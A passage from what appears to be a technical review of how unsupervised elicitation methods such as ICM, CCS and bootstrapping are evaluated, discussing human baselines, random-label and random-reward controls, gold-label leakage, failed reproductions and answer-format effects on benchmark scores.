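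Changing the judge can reverse a close result. Dubois and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 52,000 by how often judges preferred their responses to those of a fixed reference model. Human judges preferred the 10,000-example model's responses 44.3% of the time and the 52,000-example model's 40.7% of the time. With language models as judges, the figures were 36.7% and 39.2%. Human and AI judges agreed closely on the overall ranking of the methods, so an AI judge is more trustworthy when the differences are large.

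The choice of test data can matter just as much. *IsoVRBench* (2026) compares two reward models for video with the same underlying network, size and architecture. The researchers trained one of them without human preference labels and compared it with an existing model that had learned from such labels:

| Benchmark | Without human labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 60.1 | 56.3 |
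| VideoGen-RewardBench | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| GenAI-Bench | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 61.2 | 66.4 |

The human-supervised model seems to have learned partly which video generators people tend to prefer. That shortcut can work well on preference benchmarks, where knowing which two generators are being compared is enough to predict 74% to 78% of the labels. On VBench-2.0, the model underrated the two generators that were missing from its training data. A test with the same biases as the human training labels can therefore make those labels look better than they are.

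### What a fair human baseline needs

Claims that machines outperform people have often relied on weak human baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. The best systems outscored people on six of them. On one test, the human score was based on only 3% of the questions the systems answered. On another, annotators earned $3.60 an hour.

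In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend giving people and machines matching test items, choosing participants with suitable expertise, running a pilot and checking that participants are paying attention. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, researchers should report how many participants they had, how they recruited them, and the participants' qualifications and resources. A reader could then tell whether 60% accuracy came from experts working carefully or from people rushing through an unfamiliar task.

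These recommendations are for studies in which people take the test themselves. When people instead supply training labels, the fair baseline is a model trained on those labels. Both methods should use the same base model and training items, and should use labels in the same way, whether in a prompt or for fine-tuning. Researchers should also put equal effort into choosing settings for each method.

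Several people should label each item, at least on tasks where individuals often disagree. In the gender study, three to five votes per item gave most of the benefit. Researchers with a fixed budget may do better to label more items once than fewer items several times, so they should try both. Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing each person's answers, which would let others recalculate the result with a different voting rule.

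Testing against several numbers of human labels is more informative than testing against one. The Sonnet experiment would have looked like a clear win for ICM if it had stopped at 512 human labels. A curve of accuracy against labelling cost would let readers find where human labels become the better choice for them. Scores for each kind of task are useful for the same reason.

People could also be more selective about which examples they label. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how different personas would answer survey questions, then collected human labels for the four answers in which the model had least confidence. It held those labels fixed and ran ICM again. Accuracy improved substantially for the three lowest-scoring personas, by up to 33%, with no statistically significant change for the others. If a few labels can correct ICM's worst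 failures, anyone who can collect some should compare ICM with this combination of ICM and human labels, as well as with human labels alone.

Another option is easy-to-hard generalization, where people label only the items they can judge reliably. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this approach alongside unsupervised methods and combinations of the two on deliberately difficult datasets. The combinations sometimes did better, but no method they tested worked reliably on all three challenges.

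## Running controls with random labels and simpler methods

Comparing a method with a floor and a ceiling shows how much it gains, but not which part of it produces the gain. ICM recovered 96% to 97% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels on two benchmarks. The gain may come from its search for coherent labels or from something much simpler, such as showing the model a few examples of the task. To find out, researchers can run a control that removes or replaces the method's distinctive idea and keeps everything else the same. If the score hardly changes, the idea wasn't contributing much.

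### CCS without its loss

The distinctive idea of CCS is its loss, which favours probes that give confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. CCS also uses contrast pairs and subtracts each group's mean, and researchers can keep both steps without the loss.

One way is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary the most. For each question, researchers subtract the activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text. They run PCA on these differences and answer each question according to which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. In the earlier example with two activations, the difference for the cats question is (0, 2.25). If the first number is also close to zero for other questions, nearly all the variation is in the second, which depends on truth.

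Burns and colleagues tested PCA in 2022, along with a related method that looks for a direction in which the differences form two well-separated clusters. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* repeats the observation that PCA is roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS. That figure compares raw accuracies, and the comparison looks different from a higher floor:

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Share of CCS's accuracy | Share of CCS's gain over chance | Share of CCS's gain over calibrated zero-shot |
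|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two clusters | 69.8 | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| PCA | 69.2 | 97% | 91% | 50% |

PCA achieved 97% of CCS's accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because random guessing would achieve 70%. The contrast pairs still seem to account for most of the gain over chance. But CCS beat a well-adjusted prompt by only 4 points, and PCA beat it by 2. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 4.7 for PCA.

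Even the remaining 2 points might not come from the loss, because CCS learns a constant that shifts its cut-off, while PCA always uses zero. Comparing AUROCs, which don't depend on the cut-off, would help separate the two explanations.

PCA also keeps more of the original idea than it seems to. Suppose x and y are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both have a mean of zero after the subtraction, so the variance of their difference is

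Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term adds to the variance when x and y have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. PCA therefore favors much the same pattern as the CCS loss, although it wasn't designed around the logic of negation. Schouten and Bloem rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of equation that PCA solves, and got similar performance. These results show that researchers don't need the special loss, but consistency may still matter.

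*Challenges* also compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. Two methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a share of the questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

if their errors were independent. For two methods with 80% accuracy, that is 68%. The observed agreement was higher than this formula predicts in every case, which supports the view that the consistency condition adds little. It is fairly weak support, though. Both methods read the same activations, and some questions are harder than others, so even quite different methods would tend to fail on the same ones. It would be more informative to check whether CCS agrees with PCA more than it agrees with a labelled probe of similar accuracy.

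Another control uses untrained probes with random weights. In the later replication of CCS, these probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets when each was scored by the better of its two readings. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five, and he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. That is a fair defence of CCS, which was clearly better than random probes. *Challenges* adopted random probes as its floor for this kind of experiment.

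Shrivastava and colleagues tried a probe inspired by ICM's mutual predictability as another substitute. It performed about as well as CCS and often came very close to the labelled ceiling. They suggest that both methods look for a direction that separates the items by a wide margin, and that this works surprisingly well on ordinary datasets.

### Taking ICM apart

Shrivastava and colleagues then asked which parts of ICM matter. They list five:

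- a prompt containing examples with random labels, which is how ICM's search begins
- bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions become the examples for its next predictions
- bootstrapping from confident predictions, so that the model labels easy items before hard ones
- logical consistency between labels
- mutual predictability, the part of the score that measures how well the labels predict one another

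They built simple methods from the first four and left out the fifth, using the same base models and datasets as Wen and colleagues. They report the following shares of the gap recovered on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca:

| Method | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping and consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the first column, the floor is zero-shot accuracy and the ceiling is a prompt with many gold-labelled examples. In the second, the floor is the untrained model and the ceiling is the model fine-tuned on gold labels. The fine-tuning labels in the first row are the model's own predictions after it has seen a few randomly labelled examples.

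**Random labels.** The researchers picked training items at random and marked half of them True and half False, without regard to the answers. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, from roughly 51% to 61%, and more examples didn't help. With gold labels, accuracy continued to rise to about 68% at 16 examples. The share recovered by random labels is

(61 − 51) / (68 − 51) = 59%

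So the correct labels accounted for only 7 of the 17 points. The other 10 came from showing the model maths problems with proposed solutions, each followed by the word True or False. The model learns from these examples what sort of task it has and how to answer.

The better floor for a new method on GSM8K is therefore 61%. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of few-shot prompting with gold labels, which left almost nothing for a more sophisticated method to recover.

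Small flaws in a prompt can change the size of this effect. Wen and colleagues used prompts that ended with a space. Llama models' vocabulary usually attaches a space to the front of the next word, so after a trailing space the models mostly predict numbers. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, zero-shot accuracy improved slightly, and accuracy with randomly labelled examples improved more.

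**Bootstrapping.** The few-shot version has three steps:

1. Ask the model zero-shot about a random batch of training items.
2. Put eight of those items in a prompt with the model's own answers, four True and four False, and use it to label a second batch.
3. Use 128 items from the second batch, again half True and half False, as the examples for the test questions.

Iterating can work even if the first answers are poor, because random labels already help, and labels somewhat better than random also hint to the model what True means in this task. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with gold-labelled examples, while accuracy on GSM8K took two rounds to improve much. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most 1 or 2 points.

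The researchers had guessed that ICM benefits from labelling easy items first. To test this, they kept only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False answers from each batch of 512. This improved results on TruthfulQA after one round, but over several rounds it was not much better than choosing at random.

**Consistency.** To remove contradictions on GSM8K, the researchers find the solution to each problem that the model rates most likely to be true. If its score is above zero, they label it True, along with any others that reach the same answer, and label the rest False. With invented scores, four solutions to a problem might change as follows:

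| Final answer | Model's score for "True" | Label from the score alone | Label after the consistency step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | True | True |
| 5 | −0.3 | False | True |
| 8 | 0.4 | True | False |
| 12 | −0.9 | False | False |

This corrects two labels if the answer is 5, but if the answer is 8, it removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. The gain comes from comparing solutions with each other instead of judging each one separately, much as CCS compares the two texts of a contrast pair.

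Fine-tuning on zero-shot answers that had gone through this step was enough to almost match gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA, even though the consistency rule there relies on gold labels. The researchers used the step only on training items, since someone with a real question might have just one proposed answer to check.

Random labels don't always help. On the blog posts from the gender experiment, prompts with random labels did significantly worse than zero-shot prompts, although one round of bootstrapping matched gold labels. Zero-shot accuracy was about 75% in these tests, compared with 78% for prompts with many gold-labelled examples. Researchers should therefore measure both zero-shot and random-label accuracy and use the higher one as the baseline.

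The simple methods are also much faster. Bootstrapping up to 128 examples took about 40 minutes for 1,000 items, and bootstrapping up to 32 examples took a few minutes, while ICM took hours for 256 items on the same dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap on datasets like these "is not a very high bar".

That conclusion is well supported, but the experiments don't show that mutual predictability is useless. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test it directly, and they point out that bootstrapping may increase it anyway, since the model sees earlier labels when it chooses each new one. They also took their ICM scores from Wen and colleagues' paper, which used less favourable prompts, so small differences between the methods mean little.

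Wen and colleagues' version of ICM for long texts also blurs the distinction between ICM and bootstrapping. It relabels the data in rounds and removes contradictions each time, which is very close to bootstrapping with consistency. The Claude assistants they trained without human labels are therefore evidence for bootstrapping with consistency at least as much as for the original ICM search.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

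Wen and colleagues ran a different control to check whether a base model tolerates wrong labels on these benchmarks, in which case any labels of similar accuracy would work as well as gold labels. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with errors in random places, and used each set as examples in a long prompt. ICM's labels always led to substantially better results. They suspect this is because ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

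*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* applies a similar control to four datasets about values and preferences. In GlobalOpinionQA, for example, a model must predict the most common answer to a survey question in each of 13 countries. A base model labels example questions with ICM, and an instruction-tuned version of the same model sees those examples before answering new questions.

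To build the control, the researchers changed ICM's labels at random until accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original but coherence was lower. Suppose 80 of 100 labels are correct. Reversing ten correct labels and ten wrong ones leaves 80 correct, but the new errors have no pattern. They averaged the results over five sets of labels changed this way.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM's labels did about as well as gold labels on all four datasets:

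| Dataset | What the model predicts or writes | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Majority opinion in a country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Majority opinion of a US political group | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Which response a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | An answer representing a political group | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

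On GlobalOpinionQA, between 72% and 89% of the labels were correct, depending on the country. ICM beat the control in 23 of 24 combinations of six models and four datasets, and in the remaining one every method was close to chance. This is good evidence that the pattern of label errors matters as well as their number.

The size of the effect is less clear. The paper puts ICM's lead over the control on GlobalOpinionQA at roughly eight points and describes the control as no better than zero-shot prompting. But a breakdown of the same dataset in its appendix gives the following averages, with a slightly lower score for gold labels:

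| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gap from zero-shot to gold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 0 |
| Random labels | 61.4 | −0.36 |
| Same accuracy as ICM, random errors | 67.0 | 0.44 |
| ICM labels | 71.7 | 1.11 |
| Gold labels | 70.9 | 1 |

ICM beat the control by 4.7 points, and the control beat using no examples by 3.1 points. ICM's lead over the control ranged from zero to 8.5 points across the four parts of the data. Coherence still looks valuable here, but mostly accurate labels with random errors seem to have helped too.

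Another possible explanation is that the control does worse because its errors are more glaring, whether or not coherence matters in itself. ICM is probably wrong most often on items that the model finds difficult, while random errors also fall on easy ones. An example that marks 2 + 2 = 4 as False could confuse a model more than a wrong label on an obscure claim. Researchers could test this by placing the control's errors only on items where the model is unsure.

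### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Shrivastava and colleagues' results suggest that simple methods are nearly enough, and the other two groups' results suggest that coherence is important. These findings are compatible because the experiments change different things. The equal-accuracy controls keep the number of errors fixed but destroy the pattern in the labels. The simple methods replace ICM's search but may produce labels with much the same pattern. So coherence could matter even if ICM's search uses more compute than necessary to achieve it.

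The results for random labels are harder to reconcile. Random labels recovered 59% of the gap on GSM8K but did worse than no examples on GlobalOpinionQA. One likely reason is the choice of model. A base model can learn a lot about the task's format from examples, whereas an instruction-tuned model probably understands it already. On GlobalOpinionQA, the base model's zero-shot accuracy was 54.3%, almost 10 points lower than the instruction-tuned model's. The type of task may matter too, since random labels about a country's opinions give a misleading picture of that country.

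The two groups also disagree about consistency. Shrivastava and colleagues rank consistency and bootstrapping among the most useful parts of ICM. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part, because removing consistency often didn't lower the best accuracy ICM could reach. Removing it did make results more variable, and on Alpaca the search then almost always ended up giving every item the same label. Best accuracy is the wrong measure for a method without labels, because nobody could tell which run had achieved it. Consistency would look more important if it were judged by average accuracy.

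A direct comparison between ICM's labels and bootstrapped labels is missing. Researchers could make both sets equally accurate and measure how well the labels in each set predict one another. This would show whether ICM's search produces more coherent labels and whether the extra coherence raises test accuracy.

### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

A similar dispute arose over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program scores each correct answer 1 and the rest 0. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

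Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with less informative ones. For a random reward, they gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. They also tried rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer, and answers that matched a common answer known to be wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba specialised in maths, improved with all of them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

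| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 74% |

Rewarding the model's most common answer, a form of unsupervised elicitation, recovered 93% of the gap. That is less impressive given that rewarding answers at random recovered 74%. Measured from that random baseline, the method recovered 5.7 of the remaining 7.7 points, which is also 74%.

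Random rewards often failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that use few or no labels, and again found strong gains on Qwen and often none elsewhere. They recommend testing new training methods on several model families. The coherence study did so, using Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, whereas Wen and colleagues relied mainly on Llama.

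Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one training step can raise the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a word's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. They argue that random rewards therefore tend to amplify what the model already does often. Qwen often wrote out its reasoning as computer code, without running it. Before training, its answers with code were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the others. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

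But this can explain only part of the gain. If both accuracies stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would increase overall accuracy by about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would increase it by only 11.5. So the answers themselves must have become more accurate, or other habits must have changed too.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had memorised the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released later, the rate was 0% for both models. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in Qwen's training data, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random and other uninformative rewards lead Qwen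 to retrieve stored answers.

The baseline was also too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, which the base model had never learned. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

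Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They also calculated that clipping's effect is too small to be a useful training signal. They suggest instead that random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes in a strong model because it gives few wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

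In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn. They compared versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training and tested them on newly generated maths problems. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only once the model had entered mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text.

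To rule out differences in the rewarded answers as the cause, they trained two versions of the model on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training. The later version gained more on average, whichever of the two had written the answers, so the stronger model's advantage did not come only from writing fewer wrong answers.

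Another test replaced the maths problems with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. This resembles the effect of random labels in a prompt, where a description of the task helps even without information about the right answers.

The largest of these gains come from the best of many runs. When the later version of OLMo trained on the earlier version's answers, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the mean gain was only 4.5 points over all 16 runs, and about 0.4 points without the best one. Finding that run required correct answers to the test problems, so the mean is a better guide to what random rewards can achieve without labels.

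## Checking that the gold-label reference is sound

The share of the gap recovered depends on a floor and a ceiling, and either can be misleading. A confusing prompt lowers the floor. Too few gold labels, or gold labels from a different kind of data, can lower the ceiling. Information from the gold labels can also leak into a method that should work without them. Small errors matter because ICM scored only 1.1 points below gold labels on each of its two main benchmarks.

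### Training sets large enough to teach

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, performance with gold labels rose by about 10 points, while performance with their simple unsupervised methods rose less or collapsed. The reason may be that a large training set teaches the model something new as well as eliciting what it already knows.

Elicitation may need very few labels. Suppose a base model could interpret a task in 16 ways. For example, "True" could mean correct, well written or popular. If each label rules out half of the remaining interpretations, four labels are enough to find the right one, and more labels add nothing. Donoway and colleagues use a similar example to explain how a little fine-tuning can greatly improve a model that already has the capability.

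Learning something new usually takes more data. Donoway and colleagues compare it to collecting a full set of coupons when each draw is random. Suppose a task depends on 4,000 facts that the model lacks, and each training item teaches one of them at random. On average, 2,560 items would cover about 47% of the facts, and 30,000 would cover more than 99.9%.

A gold-label ceiling from a small training set mostly measures elicitation. With a large training set, it also measures learning from the labels, which an unsupervised method can't be expected to match.

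Shrivastava and colleagues think their larger runs taught the model something new. This is plausible, but larger runs also involve more training steps, which might have brought out more of what the model already knew. Researchers could help settle the question by measuring excess description length for gold-label training sets of different sizes. Donoway and colleagues expect the information absorbed per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if training only elicits a capability, whereas it may rise for a while if training teaches a new one.

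The collapse of some unsupervised methods is a separate problem, which occurred when the model kept relabelling the data as it trained. Assigning the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but a larger training set still didn't improve the versions based on random labels or bootstrapping.

The right ceiling depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to pay for 30,000 labels needs the large-data score. The small-data score is better for judging elicitation alone, provided that about 2,000 labels are enough to bring out all of the model's existing ability.

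### Prompts that lower the floor

The trailing space in Wen and colleagues' prompts could make a model fail questions it can otherwise answer. In an example from Shrivastava and colleagues, a model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when a space followed "is", it gave a distance from Spain.

On the blog posts from the gender experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues got a much higher floor than the original study and a slightly lower ceiling. They aren't sure why, though differences in the prompts may be part of the reason. The effect on three hypothetical methods would be:

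| | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | About 65% | About 75% |
| Accuracy with many gold-labelled examples | About 80% | About 78% |
| Gap | 15 points | 3 points |
| Share recovered by a method with 74% accuracy | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| Share recovered by a method with 77% accuracy | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Share recovered by a method with 79% accuracy | 0.93 | 1.33 |

A method with 74% accuracy looks fairly successful in the original study but does worse than a plain prompt in the rerun. The share is also much less stable in the rerun, where one extra point of accuracy raises it by 33 percentage points, compared with 7 in the original.

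ICM's reported accuracy of 79.7% would give a share of 1.57 with the rerun's floor and ceiling, but that figure isn't meaningful because it combines a score from one setup with references from another. Researchers who improve a prompt need to remeasure the floor, the method and the ceiling. ICM's accuracy on this task may well hold up, but a plain prompt could apparently achieve most of it.

A similar problem affects reinforcement learning. Many evaluations use a program to find the final answer in a model's text. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a base model that wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". After reinforcement learning, the model put the letter B in a box, a common way to show final answers in maths. A program that looked only for boxes scored the first answer as wrong and the second as right.

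On 500 science questions, that program measured a 30.6-point improvement in accuracy from training. A program that could read both kinds of answer measured 9.8 points on the same outputs. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the average improvement fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 with the second program. About 82% of the average reported gain therefore came from the format of the answers.

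Lyu checked this by having language models read a sample of the responses, and got 77%. Even when the prompt asked for a box, format still accounted for 79% of the gain. But the 82% covers only comparisons with a clear reported gain, and it depends on which programs Lyu paired with which benchmarks. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format explained almost none of the gain.

The tests of ICM compare the probabilities of "True" and "False", so they can't make exactly this error, but they are still vulnerable to the same general problem. Training can teach a model how to answer, which makes the untrained model look less knowledgeable by comparison than it is. Lyu's remedy requires only rescoring saved outputs, and publishing those outputs would let others do the same.

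### A consistency rule that uses gold labels

ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the gold labels. For the question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all false. The choice of rule determines how many ways there are to label them:

| Rule | Labels it allows | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
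| No rule | Any combination | 16 |
| Different cities can't both be the biggest | One True, or none | 5 |
| Answers with the same gold label must get the same predicted label | All True or all False | 2 |

The second rule uses only logic, while the third needs the gold labels. It leaves two possibilities, all True or all False, and all True is absurd because four cities can't all be the biggest. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this may make the all-True labels hard for a model to predict, which makes ICM more likely to choose the all-False labels. ICM could then label all four answers correctly without using knowledge of the cities' populations.

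The rule can also help when a question has both true and false answers. Suppose a model judges each of six answers correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. The rule leaves two possible sets of labels, one completely right and one completely wrong. Choosing the set that agrees with more of the model's judgements, and tossing a coin to break ties, would be right about 84% of the time. Label accuracy would rise by 14 points even though the model had learned nothing about the answers. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a model that misunderstands a question is likely to misjudge several of its answers.

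This leak helps the method get closer to the gold-label ceiling but doesn't change the ceiling itself. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, which gives their own consistency methods the same advantage on TruthfulQA. A fairer version would ask a model which answers contradict each other, without using the gold labels.

### Using labels to choose layers and settings

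Gold labels can also influence a result through choices researchers make after seeing the scores. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they picked the CCS probe's layer and reading by test accuracy, and CCS scored 53% on Alpaca.

Selection alone could explain that score. If ten independent probes guessed at random on a test of 933 pairs, the size of Alpaca's, taking the better reading of each probe and then the best of the ten would give about 53% accuracy on average. A large Llama model has more than ten layers, but neighbouring layers produce similar results, so they aren't independent attempts.

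The selection favoured the competing method here, so it can't explain ICM's lead. Researchers who selected their own method's layer this way would overstate what the method can do without labels. Burns and colleagues avoid this problem by using loss to choose among training runs.

Wen and colleagues also avoided using labels to set α, the weight on mutual predictability. Other choices are harder to make without labels. They started the search with about eight randomly labeled examples because a small number worked well in practice, which is difficult to know without measuring accuracy on some dataset. Making such choices on one dataset and testing on others limits how much they bias the results.

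### Gold labels from another model

The gold labels for GSM8K depend partly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the reasoning steps, so a solution that reaches the right number can still be labeled False. Any mistakes Sonnet made in checking would carry into the gold labels.

Random mistakes do little harm to the share of the gap recovered. If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the models' errors, then

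measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) · true accuracy

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 77%. But these errors shrink every difference between the floor, the method and the ceiling by the same factor of 0.9, which cancels out when researchers divide one difference by another.

Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose Sonnet tends to reject valid solutions that take an unusual route. A model trained on its labels could learn to reject them too, and the test would count those rejections as correct. ICM never sees Sonnet's labels, so it would be marked wrong for accepting them. If this bias affected only about 1% of the test solutions, it could account for the whole difference between ICM and gold labels on GSM8K. There is no direct evidence that Sonnet has this bias, but the difference is too small to rule it out.

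Checking the reasoning can also conflict with the simple methods' consistency step, which gives the same label to every solution with the same final answer. If two solutions reach the right answer but only one has sound reasoning, that step must mislabel one of them.

People could check the test solutions on which the ICM-trained and gold-trained models disagree. Only these affect the difference in accuracy between the two models, so this would take much less work than checking the whole test set.

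Gold labels written by people also involve judgement. For example, Saint Petersburg is a wrong answer to the TruthfulQA question only if Istanbul, which is partly in Asia, counts as a European city.

### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM on Alpaca and the gender task using the official code. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings were the same as in the original experiments. These were the accuracies of the labels as the search progressed:

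| Dataset | Highest label accuracy | Later label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | About 75% | About 46%, before the search had labelled all 256 items |
| Gender | About 65% | About 60% |

For 256 items, 46% is within the normal range for guessing. The gender labels never reached the 75% accuracy that the same researchers got from zero-shot prompts, though those prompts may have been better than the ones in the official code. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

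Stopping the Alpaca search at its peak would have made it look like a success, but finding that peak required the gold labels.

A stopping rule is legitimate if it doesn't depend on gold labels. For example, researchers could stop when ICM's own score, U, stops improving. Knowing how U changed during the failed runs would help explain them. If U kept rising while accuracy fell, the search was working but U was a poor measure of accuracy. If U fell too, the search itself was probably at fault.

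These failures are hard to reconcile with the original results, in which accuracy on Alpaca varied by only about 0.7 points across three runs. But a difference in software or data could explain the discrepancy, and the coauthor's separate replication supports ICM, so the failures don't show that the original results were wrong.

Some evidence from outside the original team suggests that ICM works. Alizadeh and colleagues applied it to moral judgements with four models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. On a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Fine-tuning on those labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, or better. Results were weaker on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant, where accuracy with the smaller Llama model rose only from 52% to 60%.

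ICM can therefore work beyond the original experiments. But Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test Alpaca or the gender task, so their success doesn't explain the failed runs. For now, the original Alpaca result deserves less confidence than its small error bars suggest.

The compute ICM needs makes it harder to find out more. The number of network runs grows with the square of the number of items, so a single search over 2,560 items would need at least 3.3 million runs. Splitting the items into ten batches of 256 reduces this to about 330,000, but each label then has fewer others to fit with.

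If each batch took three hours, 30,000 items would take about two weeks, so Shrivastava and colleagues understandably didn't test ICM on the larger training sets. Alizadeh and colleagues likewise used only 2,024 of about 1.7 million available judgements because of the compute required. According to Anthropic, bootstrapping often gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

### Gold labels from another domain

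A ceiling also depends on where its gold labels come from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of human or AI preferences and tested them on another. In one experiment, they trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. Both datasets compare two responses by how helpful they are, but HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long on average.

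A small Llama model learned from gold labels and then labelled data for a larger one. The researchers kept the larger model's activations close to their original values so that it wouldn't adapt too closely to HelpSteer3. Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was:

| Model | Source of its training labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (floor) | HelpSteer3 gold labels | 52.96 |
| Large model | Small model's labels on HelpSteer3 | 61.15 |
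| Large model | HelpSteer3 gold labels | 60.98 |
| Large model | Anthropic Helpful gold labels | 72.64 |

The method has a PGR of 102% with the HelpSteer3 ceiling, so it seems to have recovered the whole gap. With the Anthropic Helpful ceiling, its PGR is only 42%.

Le and colleagues split the remaining shortfall into two parts:

target ceiling − method = (target ceiling − source ceiling) + (source ceiling − method)

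In this example, the shortfall is 11.49 points: training on gold labels from the wrong dataset accounts for 11.66, and the method recovers 0.17 by slightly outperforming the source ceiling. Averaged over all the transfer tests, the change of dataset accounted for a loss of 5.22 points and the use of weak labels for only another 0.23. The method was therefore nearly as good as gold labels from the same source, but those gold labels were a poor substitute for ones from the target.

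A source ceiling can even be lower than the floor. In a repeat of this experiment with Qwen models, the small model (the floor) scored 59.43% on Anthropic Helpful, while the large model trained on HelpSteer3 gold labels (the source ceiling) scored 58.40%.

This matters for the tasks unsupervised elicitation is meant for. If people can't label a task reliably, the only gold labels available come from other tasks, so researchers can measure a source ceiling but not a target ceiling. A method could match the source ceiling and still leave much of the model's ability unused, and no one could measure how much.

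## Testing whether high accuracy means the truth was found

Even with a sound floor and ceiling, high accuracy doesn't show what a method is tracking. On an ordinary benchmark, the true answer usually matches popular opinion, and often also the feature of the data that stands out most in the model's activations. A method that tracks any of the three can score well.

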